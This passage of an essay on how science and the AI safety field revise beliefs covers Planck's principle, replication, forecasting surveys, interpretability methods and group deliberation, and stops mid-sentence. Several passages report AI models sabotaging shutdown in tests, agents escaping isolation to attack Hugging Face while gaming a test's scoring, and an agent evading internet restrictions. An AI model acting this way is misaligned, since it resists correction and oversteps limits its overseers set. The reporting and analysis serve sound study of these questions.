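
Planck's principle, named after the physicist Max Planck, holds that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they are persuaded. If this is right, a field can update even if few of its scientists change their minds, but only as one generation replaces another. Earlier researchers tested whether established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas, and found little evidence that they are.

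Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for a similar effect in ordinary biomedical research. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and used keywords, titles and abstracts to define the 3,076 small subfields those scientists had worked in. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. The two groups had developed similarly before the deaths.

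Afterwards, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by about 9%. The increase was largest, about 38%, among papers that later ranked in the top 1% for citations. Most of the new authors came from outside the subfield, and few were beginners. They worked on the subfield's central questions, but the growth came from papers that cited none of its earlier work.

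The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders away deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judged grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. The increase in outsiders after a star's death was concentrated in subfields that had lost a particularly accomplished one, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had preferred not to challenge a famous scientist. Even after a star died, outsiders entered less often where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels. Those subfields may differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that the panels were the cause.

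The study measured publications rather than beliefs, so it doesn't show whether the collaborators changed their minds. The outsiders may have held the same views for years while working on something else. The subfield's contributors changed, which is one of the three ways a group's average belief can move. On a measure of how far new work displaces earlier work, the newcomers' papers mostly added to the subfield without making older approaches obsolete.

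The study supports only part of Planck's principle. It suggests that prominent scientists can delay new ideas, but not that their opponents had been right or that science as a whole gained from their deaths. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so they did more work in one subfield by doing less in others. The effect was also small and uncertain for star scientists who died in old age, which is when most scientists die.

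### Close networks and reliable findings

A field can have plenty of new evidence and still learn little from it if the same few people produce it all. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) tested this with 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene. It compared them with a large programme of automated experiments that had measured the same drugs and genes without regard to published findings. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments found an effect in the same direction, so about half would replicate by chance.

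Among effects that appeared consistently in the automated experiments, about 60% of the claims that typically had one supporting paper replicated, compared with roughly 73% of the best-supported claims, which averaged about seven papers each. Repeated study therefore helped separate true claims from false ones, but 89% of the claims had only one supporting paper.

Two papers on the same claim also agreed more often when they shared an author (98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% when they didn't). Danchev and colleagues then examined 2,493 claims that several papers supported, and called a community centralised if a few people had written most of the papers on a claim. Widely supported claims from decentralised communities were about 45% more likely to replicate, while those from centralised communities were only about as likely to replicate as a claim in a single paper. The formula for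 correlated errors predicts this difference.

The study by Danchev and colleagues can't establish that centralisation makes findings unreliable. Suppose a team publishes a false claim, and five other laboratories test it, find no evidence for it and don't publish. The original team goes on publishing, so nearly all the papers on the claim are theirs. The community then looks centralised because the claim is false, and persuading the original team to work with more people wouldn't have made it true. The data therefore only weakly support the study's recommendation of policies that encourage decentralised research. Readers deciding whether to believe a claim have less need to know the cause, because a lack of independent confirmation is a warning sign either way.

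### The size of a field

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) argues that a field can correct itself more slowly as it grows, even though more people are looking for mistakes. Readers who face too many papers rely on the ones they already know, and researchers present their work as a contribution to those famous papers so that busy reviewers can see where it fits. New ideas also compete with so many others that none has time to spread.

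They tested this on 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects between 1960 and 2014. As electrical and electronic engineering grew, for instance, its citations became more concentrated:

| Papers published in the year | Share of citations going to the top 1% | Share going to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 16.7% | just over 20% |

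The list of leading papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Across all subjects, the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. Chu and Evans also measured disruption, which depends on whether later authors who cite a paper stop citing the work it built on. By this measure, 49% of papers were disruptive in a field with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13% in one with 100,000.

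Large fields tend to be old, and an old field may have settled on its leading papers because they are good. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans try to separate the effect of size from that of time. They find that size has an effect beyond that of time, but accept that they can't rule out other explanations. Their measure may also understate disruption in large fields. If researchers in those fields write longer reference lists, they are more likely to cite both a new paper and its predecessors, even if the new paper has changed their minds.

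A field's beliefs can change even when its list of most-cited papers doesn't. The most-cited article in molecular biology every year since 1982 describes a way of measuring protein, and Chu and Evans acknowledge that the field has changed considerably since then. Researchers could have used that method to overturn many theories. Their study gives good evidence that attention becomes concentrated as fields grow, but it doesn't measure what happens when someone publishes evidence against a famous claim.

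### What should carry over to AI safety

The case for independent confirmation carries over best from biology to AI safety, because it depends more on statistics than on how biologists organise their work. AI safety has a close-knit core of researchers, and none of the ten alignment papers Navaie checked cited an independent replication. Confirmation by different authors is also not enough if they use the same methods. In Danchev and colleagues' data, independence of methods predicted replication about as well as independence of authors. If two unconnected teams run the same test on the same language model, any fault in the test could affect both results.

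McDiarmid's result probably carries over to narrow experimental claims, such as whether a training method makes a model more honest. Fast experiments should help, since a sceptic may be able to repeat the work in days. But AI models also change quickly. If a method that worked on last year's model fails on this year's, its inventors can say that the new model is different, and they may be right. They would be more convincing if they had said beforehand which models the claim covered. There is less reason to expect researchers to respond similarly on the probability of an existential catastrophe, because no single experiment could test it the way a large replication tests one psychological effect.

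The citation results may not apply to AI safety. A critic can reply under a forum post, where the next reader will see it, so evidence against a claim might reach people sooner than it does through journals. But a field that relies on preprints has fewer editors to publish corrections, and a mistaken paper can stay on an introductory course's reading list for years.

AI safety doesn't have to wait for its established researchers to die before changing direction, because most of its members in 2025 had joined within the previous three years. Whether newcomers can change its direction depends partly on who controls the resources. Azoulay and colleagues' evidence about grant panels, though weak, is a reason for concern in a field with one dominant private donor. They also warn against applying their results to other fields, and expect insiders to have an advantage where research needs expensive,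 specialised equipment. Unreleased AI models are similar, since the companies that build them decide who can study them. But a newcomer with her own university funding can study a freely available model without the donor's money or the companies' permission. Azoulay and colleagues add that some gatekeeping may help a young field build on shared assumptions and methods.

AI safety is still small by Chu and Evans's standards. Its roughly 1,000 papers at the main machine-learning conferences in 2026 would put it near the bottom of their scale, although that count leaves out forum posts and many preprints. However, the surrounding artificial intelligence literature was already one of the ten largest subjects in their data. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)*, a 2021 blog post about their study, suggests that new tools can still spread quickly through a large field if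 a single laboratory can check that they work, and gives deep learning as an example. The post offers no data, but if it is right, a better method for finding faults in today's models could win acceptance within months. A better theory of the behavior of much more capable systems would probably take longer, because a single laboratory can't check it yet.

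## What AI safety researchers have and have not revised

AI safety researchers have revised their forecasts of AI progress several times since 2025, and one well-known team dropped most of its work on a favourite method after it failed a test. Researchers' views about why advanced AI might be dangerous have changed less, or at least less visibly. One likely reason is that a forecast about next year can be checked within a year, while researchers still disagree about what would count as evidence about systems that nobody has built.

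### Surveys of AI experts

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about AI timelines, meaning beliefs about when AI will reach a specified level of capability. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, lists the years by which the researchers gave this a 50% chance:

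| Year of survey | 50% date |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The date by which surveyed researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better than people hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 came out in that period. It then moved twelve years earlier in about a year, after the release of ChatGPT. The newer models were much better, so some of that jump was warranted. But the wording of the question affects the date more than all eight years of evidence did. AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the 50% date was 2098, even though a machine that does every task better than a person could presumably do every job.

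The surveys also can't show how many people changed their minds, because AI Impacts draws up a new list of recently published researchers each time. About 10% of those it invited to the latest survey replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to. The median chance that researchers gave to AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The median can double without concern doubling, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Only 51% of the answers were 10% or higher, so the median would have been lower if two or three people in a hundred had said 5% instead of 10%.

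The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, avoids the first problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the survey monthly and plans to continue for three years. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as learning what people believe and why. Few panelists work on AI safety, but LEAP is the best evidence available on how individuals update about AI.

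The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the forecasts that 264 experts and superforecasters made in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. They estimated how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

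Despite those small overall changes, about 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by as much. They had all lived through the same nine months of AI news, so if the evidence pointed clearly in one direction, few people should have moved far in the other. Some of this movement probably reflects how hard it is to answer a vague question the same way twice.

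Panelists have also underestimated the pace of progress on at least one question. They forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scores 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. Still, the errors in these forecasts are correlated, because a single unexpectedly fast period would make nearly all of them wrong at once.

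The panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later than the short timelines common in AI safety. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expects that agreement in 2050 if it happens. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The median superforecaster's corresponding date is 2047. The definition is demanding because it requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

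That question asks panelists to predict one another's opinions, which caused a mistake in an earlier survey. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked what percentage of the panel would eventually describe progress up to 2030 as "slow", "moderate" or "rapid", and had reported the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. A reader pointed out that the two are different. Someone certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 70% "moderate" would answer 30% for "rapid", while thinking there is almost no chance that most of the panel will choose it. A comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for revising its report and announcement.

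LEAP could also show whether people's beliefs about risk follow their beliefs about progress. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked about the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. For the period to 2050, the median expert said 1% if AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and 5% if it can match or surpass the best humans by then. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the overall estimate as 2%. Ignoring the scenarios in between, an expert with these views would arrive at 2% if she gave rapid progress a 25% chance. If she later raised that chance to 75%, she would have to double her overall estimate to 4% to be consistent with her own answers. An expert who shortened her timelines without raising her risk estimate would need some other reason for reassurance.

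### The AI Futures Project changes direction

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. Its members regularly publish their revisions and the reasons for them.

The AI Futures Project first moved its dates later, publishing a model in December 2025 that put superintelligence in 2034, whereas in its scenario *AI 2027* it arrives in 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario and that his timelines had already been longer than 2027 when he published it. Because the group also changed its model, it is hard to tell how much of the change in date was due to new evidence.

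By April 2026 they were instead moving their forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The three now thought the length of task AI can handle was doubling every 4 or 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to manage from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

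A simple calculation estimates how much each change matters. Suppose AI can handle 1.5-hour tasks, a working year is 2,000 hours, and the doubling time stays constant. With a doubling time of four months instead of 5.5, AI reaches three-year tasks about 18 months sooner. Lowering the required task length from three years to one saves another six months. The group's actual forecasting model is more complicated, but on this calculation about three quarters of the revision comes from a measured trend and a quarter from one person's impression of an AI model.

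In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They acknowledged that nobody knows what task length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any would. They therefore added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue.

The largest revision came in November, after METR had spent about eleven weeks examining AI research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

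Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

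The group calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of so large a speed-up below 4%. If another model had put it at 40%, the result would raise the odds of that model against Kokotajlo's at least tenfold, so a large revision was reasonable if METR's estimate is right. But the estimate is uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, progress would be only 1.3 times as fast, and if AI were responsible for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI would be 1.24 times. That would have surprised Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research very little, since he had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

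In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). People who shortened their timelines because of the report were therefore mostly deferring to METR, and their agreement adds little support to its estimate. METR also warned that its main index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement.

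Mowshowitz objected that those who updated on METR's report should have done so months earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing their rapid internal progress for some time, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. He made only minor changes to his own forecasts and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He has a point, since anyone who already believed the companies should have learned little from the report. But Anthropic was preparing to go public and had a financial reason to make its progress sound impressive, so it was also reasonable to wait for confirmation from an outside group. Ignoring the companies' claims completely and then accepting METR's report without reservation would be harder to defend.

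### Why the Metaculus date moved later

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later while the AI Futures dates were moving earlier. The median was October 2027 in December 2025 and, according to Metaculus's list of AGI questions, August 2028 by July 2026.

One forecast is about an automated coder, while the Metaculus question requires a single system that can pass a version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn to explore an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Better programming agents are strong evidence about when an automated coder will arrive, but only weak evidence about when one system will do all of these things. The Metaculus date also depends on whether anyone runs the tests.

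The passage of time can explain much of the delay. Suppose a forecaster always thinks there is a 3% chance that the event will happen in the next month, if it hasn't happened yet. Her median date is always about 23 months away, so after seven uneventful months it will be seven months later, although she hasn't changed her mind. The Metaculus date was 22 months away in December and 25 months away in July, so only about three months of the ten-month delay need another explanation, such as new forecasters joining or small changes in belief.

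Different definitions and forecast dates don't explain all of the disagreement, however. Metaculus also has a harder question about the first "general" AI system, which includes physical tasks. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard of an earlier set of AI predictions, reports that the median forecast for this question was 2033 in February 2026 and October 2032 by July. So forecasters on the site had hardly responded to the fast progress in programming that led the AI Futures Project to change its view in April. All these Metaculus figures predate METR's November report. The groups agree more over a longer period. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert forecast and concludes that all had shortened in recent years, but that none seemed especially reliable.

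### A research method that failed a test

Researchers can change a forecast without giving up much, but a team that abandons a research method may lose tools and expertise it spent years building. The case of sparse autoencoders is therefore a better test of whether the field can act on unwelcome results.

As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers would like to find concepts in these lists, such as "this request is dangerous", but each number contributes to many concepts and each concept involves many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Its developers train it to make the following sum as small as possible:

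error in rebuilding the original list + λ × total strength of the features used

A larger λ pushes the autoencoder to use fewer features. Researchers then look at the passages that activate a feature and try to name it. The formula doesn't reward features for matching concepts that the model uses, but researchers hoped that using only a few features at a time would make them match.

Early results from sparse autoencoders were exciting. In 2023 two groups, one at Anthropic, found that people could interpret many of the features in small models. The next year Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened one that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge constantly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind built large autoencoders too. Researchers could measure progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations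 and how few features it used to do so, but this didn't show that the features were useful for anything. OpenAI also reported a warning sign. When GPT-4 had to work from the rebuilt activations, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

Social reasons may also have drawn people in. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calling the recent surge of interest in this kind of interpretability "misguided" and attributing it to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. He offered no figures, but his account resembles an information cascade.

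In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported how well autoencoder features detected harmful requests, including kinds that differed from the training examples. The team compared them with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns from labelled examples how to weight the model's internal numbers. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. Detectors that used about twenty autoencoder features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training new autoencoders on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team said it would make basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

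The team had helped build the method, chose a test it could fail, published the failure and moved on to other work. This is how a research field should update. The update took about 18 months from the first excitement, which is faster than citations decline after failed replications in psychology. But researchers already knew how to use linear probes in 2023, so someone could have run the comparison before so many people started working on the method.

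A Stanford-led team had found in January 2025 that simpler methods beat autoencoders both at detecting concepts and at steering a model's behaviour. A second study, on more than a hundred datasets, also found little advantage, but it was only partly independent because two of its authors were on the DeepMind team. Later that year, however, another group argued that autoencoders are best for discovering concepts nobody has thought to label, which a probe can't do. DeepMind's team had also found them useful for spotting problems in a dataset. Anthropic continued to use autoencoder features, for example to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested.

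These positions are compatible with all the experiments, because a tool that is bad at detecting known concepts may still be good at finding unknown ones. It may even be useful for some teams to continue after others have left, in line with Kitcher's argument about dividing up research. DeepMind continued to move away, and the publication Transformer reported in late 2025 that the company was pulling back from some of its wider work on reverse-engineering models.

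### Garfinkel's puzzle about the early arguments

Arguments about why AI might be dangerous are harder to test than a method like the autoencoder. In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, looked back at how effective altruists interested in the long-term future had changed their views. He remembered a strong feeling a few years earlier that the risk from AI was very high, that AGI would probably come soon and suddenly, and that all the existing criticisms were weak. He thought that by 2020 people had become less confident of sudden progress and very short timelines, and were worried about a wider range of problems.

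Garfinkel doubted that new evidence could fully explain the change. Many of the arguments for gradual progress had been available for more than a decade, some of them in print, and little had happened to support longer timelines except that AGI hadn't yet arrived. People therefore either should have reached the later view sooner or were wrong to adopt it. He suspected that too few people had tried to criticise the classic arguments in the years after *Superintelligence*, that people had deferred too much, and that they had underestimated how uncertain prominent members of the community were.

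A colleague remembered the period differently. In his experience, most people who had a considered view in 2017 still held it in 2020, and the average had moved because younger researchers with a background in machine learning had joined. One of the researchers he cited as an example then pointed out that he and others had not started in machine learning but had chosen it because they already disagreed with the older approach. The colleague accepted the correction and edited his comment.

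People disagreed about whether individuals had changed their minds or newcomers had changed the average, and they had to rely on memory because nobody had surveyed the same people over the period. If Garfinkel's account of the period is accurate, it also shows that moving away from an extreme position isn't always progress, because many researchers have since returned to short timelines, now with much more data on AI's abilities.

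### What current models show about future ones

Some researchers have lowered their estimates of the danger because of language models. One, reviewing the field's progress in 2026, said his estimate had fallen over the previous five years, mainly because of the models' properties and the progress in aligning them. He still guessed that the field had done only 10–20% of the necessary work, and thought it would very probably not finish in time. Others argue that the classic case for danger relied on predictions that have failed. For instance, it assumed that AI would have an alien mind, but developers train language models to imitate human writing.

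Other researchers think current systems provide almost no evidence about future ones. In a 2023 debate on the Alignment Forum, one argued that the danger comes from systems that can model the world and pursue goals as well as humans can. Humans are the only known example of such a system, and language models may lack whatever gives humans these abilities. If so, finding that language models are harmless would be no more informative about the dangerous systems than finding that a calculator is harmless.

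The argument may be right, but it is difficult to test. When critics pressed him, its author said that nobody could tell which side was right without either studying an actual AGI or having a formal theory of how one would think. Such evidence would change his mind, but the first kind might come too late to prevent a disaster, and nobody knows how to produce the second. He also said that his view didn't depend on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, one of the predictions that critics thought had failed. He may never have held that claim, since different people have always defended different versions of the argument, though critics might suspect that he dropped it when it became inconvenient. He could settle such questions in future by writing down now which results his version rules out.

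His view also prevents him from using some evidence that would help his side, because if a model's good behaviour is no evidence about future systems, neither is its lying in a test. In practice he took a milder position, accepting that present training methods reveal something about how training shapes a system and that he might have exaggerated in his title.

Another participant took a middle position. He agreed that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is weak evidence about much more powerful systems, but thought researchers could learn more from careful experiments that deliberately give a model a dangerous trait and study how the trait responds to training. If both sides said which of these experiments' results should carry over to stronger models, they would have a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view on the larger one.

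Part of the dispute is about who has to prove what, and two people could disagree about that even if both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. The sceptic of current evidence wanted developers to prove that a larger model was safe before they built it. His main opponent thought that standard was too strict, although he himself put the chance of a huge catastrophe at 5–15%.

### Scheming research and talking apes

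In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticised tests for scheming, the experiments that worry many AI safety researchers most. A model schemes when it secretly pursues aims its developers don't want. The critics compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported that chimpanzees could form sentences, but in 1979 Herbert Terrace concluded from recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, that Nim was mostly copying his teachers.

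The critics thought that researchers studying scheming were making similar mistakes. In the critics' view, these researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, often had no control condition, and described models as wanting or deceiving without a theory of what those words meant for a machine. Transformer quotes the critics' warning that a small, close-knit group of overlapping authors had written most of the papers, which makes bias and groupthink more likely. The critics wanted better experiments because they took scheming seriously.

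Researchers can partly defend these tests because it is useful to know that a model can deceive people under some conditions, just as a crash test is useful even if few cars hit a wall at the tested speed. A single example is enough to show that a model can deceive people, but it can't show how often this happens or why, and claims about a model's motives depend on both.

Experimental controls helped narrow a dispute over why some models interfere with shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a program that was about to switch them off. Two members of DeepMind's interpretability team examined the test and found that the behaviour disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. They concluded that the models had been following ambiguous instructions, not trying to survive. Palisade then tested more models with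 explicit instructions not to interfere, and reported that some still did. Within months, this work had ruled out the simplest version of both explanations, but it didn't show why some models still interfered.

The agent incidents of 2026 happened outside such controlled tests. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 AI agents that it believed it had isolated. The agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

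People who worry about scheming can point out that the agents coordinated an attack nobody had asked for. Their critics can reply that the agents were gaming a test, as models have done for years, and that the researchers had set them up to hack. Both readings fit the facts. Suppose an incident like this had a 30% chance of happening within the year if such agents have hidden long-term aims, and the same chance if they pursue their assigned task too eagerly. The incident then doesn't favour either theory. But if it had only a 3% chance under a third theory, that developers can easily keep such agents within their limits, then it is ten times as likely under either of the first two theories as under the third.

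In the 2023 debate, the opponent who gave a 5–15% chance of catastrophe said the figure wasn't higher because he expected companies to deal with problems as they came up. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack, which fits his prediction. But the Press Trust of India reported that in September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access during training, which doesn't fit the prediction.

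## What group discussion does to accuracy

People who disagree about what a result or an incident means usually talk it over. In deliberation, people exchange reasons and evidence and may then revise their judgements. This can combine the different evidence that members hold, which averaging their final probabilities can't do properly. It can also let one person notice a mistake in another's reasoning. Both benefits depend on people sharing their reasons, not just their answers. Psychologists have been testing since the 1960s whether real discussions have these benefits.

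### Hidden profiles

A hidden profile is a decision in which the group's combined evidence favours one option while the part that each member holds favours another. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, describe a case with eleven equally convincing facts, seven for option A and four for option B. Suppose that Nadia, Paul and Kim are choosing between two research proposals and know these facts:

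| | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Paul | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Kim | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

All three prefer B, by four facts to three. If they told one another everything, they would all prefer A, by seven to four.

Stasser and Titus expected real groups to fall short of this, because people mention only some of what they know. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact, a fact all three know has a 66% chance of coming up, and a fact only one knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they prefer. Suppose the chance is 40% for facts that favour B and 20% for facts that favour A. On average, about 3.1 facts for B come up and only 1.7 for A. To change her mind, Nadia needs to hear at least two new facts for A, and she hears that many less than a fifth of the time. If she treats the repeated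 facts for B as further support, she will leave more convinced of B than when she arrived.

In one experiment, groups of four students chose among three invented candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member read all four of his bad points but only two of his good ones, although the group together had all eight. Only about 18% of these groups chose him. Information split in this way is called a hidden profile. In 2012 Li Lu and two colleagues combined 65 studies of this kind and found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the information.

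Longer discussions don't help if people spend them on what everyone already knows. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts they shared, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Research fields have many unshared facts, such as one laboratory's unpublished failure to repeat the result of a famous paper that everyone has read.

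Some changes make groups better at finding the hidden answer. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) gave students a murder mystery. Those who believed they had enough clues to solve it did better than those who thought they could only make a judgement. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2006 that initial disagreement helped, even when nobody started with the right answer. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured option, made better decisions than groups that talked freely. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out.

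### Group polarization

Discussion often moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned, an effect psychologists call group polarization. In 1961 James Stoner, a student at MIT, found that groups recommended riskier choices than their members had recommended alone. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that French students who already liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussion, and that their dislike of Americans also grew. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* combines 126 results from 33 articles and finds an overall shift towards risk, although individual studies have disagreed.

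One explanation is that members know different arguments for the same side. Suppose Nadia, Paul and Kim all know the same four facts for B and the same four for A, and each also knows a different fifth fact for A. Each starts with five facts for A and four for B, and after a full exchange each has seven for A and four for B. If the facts are independent, each has a likelihood ratio of 2, and everyone was at even odds before learning any of them, then each member's probability that A is better rises from 67% to 89%. They have become more extreme without making any mistake, because the combined evidence supports 89%.

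The other explanation is social comparison. People like to hold the views their group admires at least as strongly as their peers do. When they find that others hold such a view more strongly than they had assumed, they strengthen their own view, although they have learned nothing about the question. Daniel Isenberg concluded in a 1986 review that both processes occur and that persuasive arguments usually have the larger effect.

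An outsider who sees a group move from 67% to 89% can't tell whether its members heard new arguments, but members can help by naming the arguments that were new to them. Even new arguments can mislead if most of the arguments the group knows favor one side, as may happen in a community that recruited by persuasion and lost its doubters. Its members could share everything they know, weigh it honestly and still end up too confident.

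### Judging other people's reasons

In 2011 the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber gave a more hopeful account of argument. They proposed that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and evaluating their attempts to persuade, rather than for thinking alone. People can be lazy and biased when they produce reasons for their own views, because listeners will object to the weak ones. But they have to judge other people's reasons carefully to avoid being misled. If this is right, people who disagree should reason better together than separately.

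In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, participants had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of individuals solved the puzzle, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues tested more directly whether people are more critical of arguments they think are someone else's. They showed participants their own earlier arguments as if another person had written them. Of those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected the arguments, and they were more likely to reject the bad ones.

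Both experiments used logic problems, where people can recognise the right answer once somebody explains it, but listeners are less reliable on contested questions. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found that supporters and opponents of the death penalty each rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing. Mercier and Sperber can reply that their theory only requires people to judge others' reasons better than their own, and that it predicts poor results when everyone in a group agrees at the start. Their evolutionary explanation is hard to test, but the advice to seek out people who disagree doesn't depend on it.

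*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for that advice. Participants answered two-choice questions about little-known science and technology. After reading a debate in which two copies of an AI model defended opposite answers, people went from 41% correct to 58%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. People who heard an AI adviser argue for only one answer did not improve (51% before, 49% after). In another condition, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63% to 62%. They had all read the same debate, so they probably had little to tell one another.

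### The Delphi method

In the early 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, at the RAND Corporation, developed a way for experts to exchange reasons without meeting. The Delphi method usually works like this:

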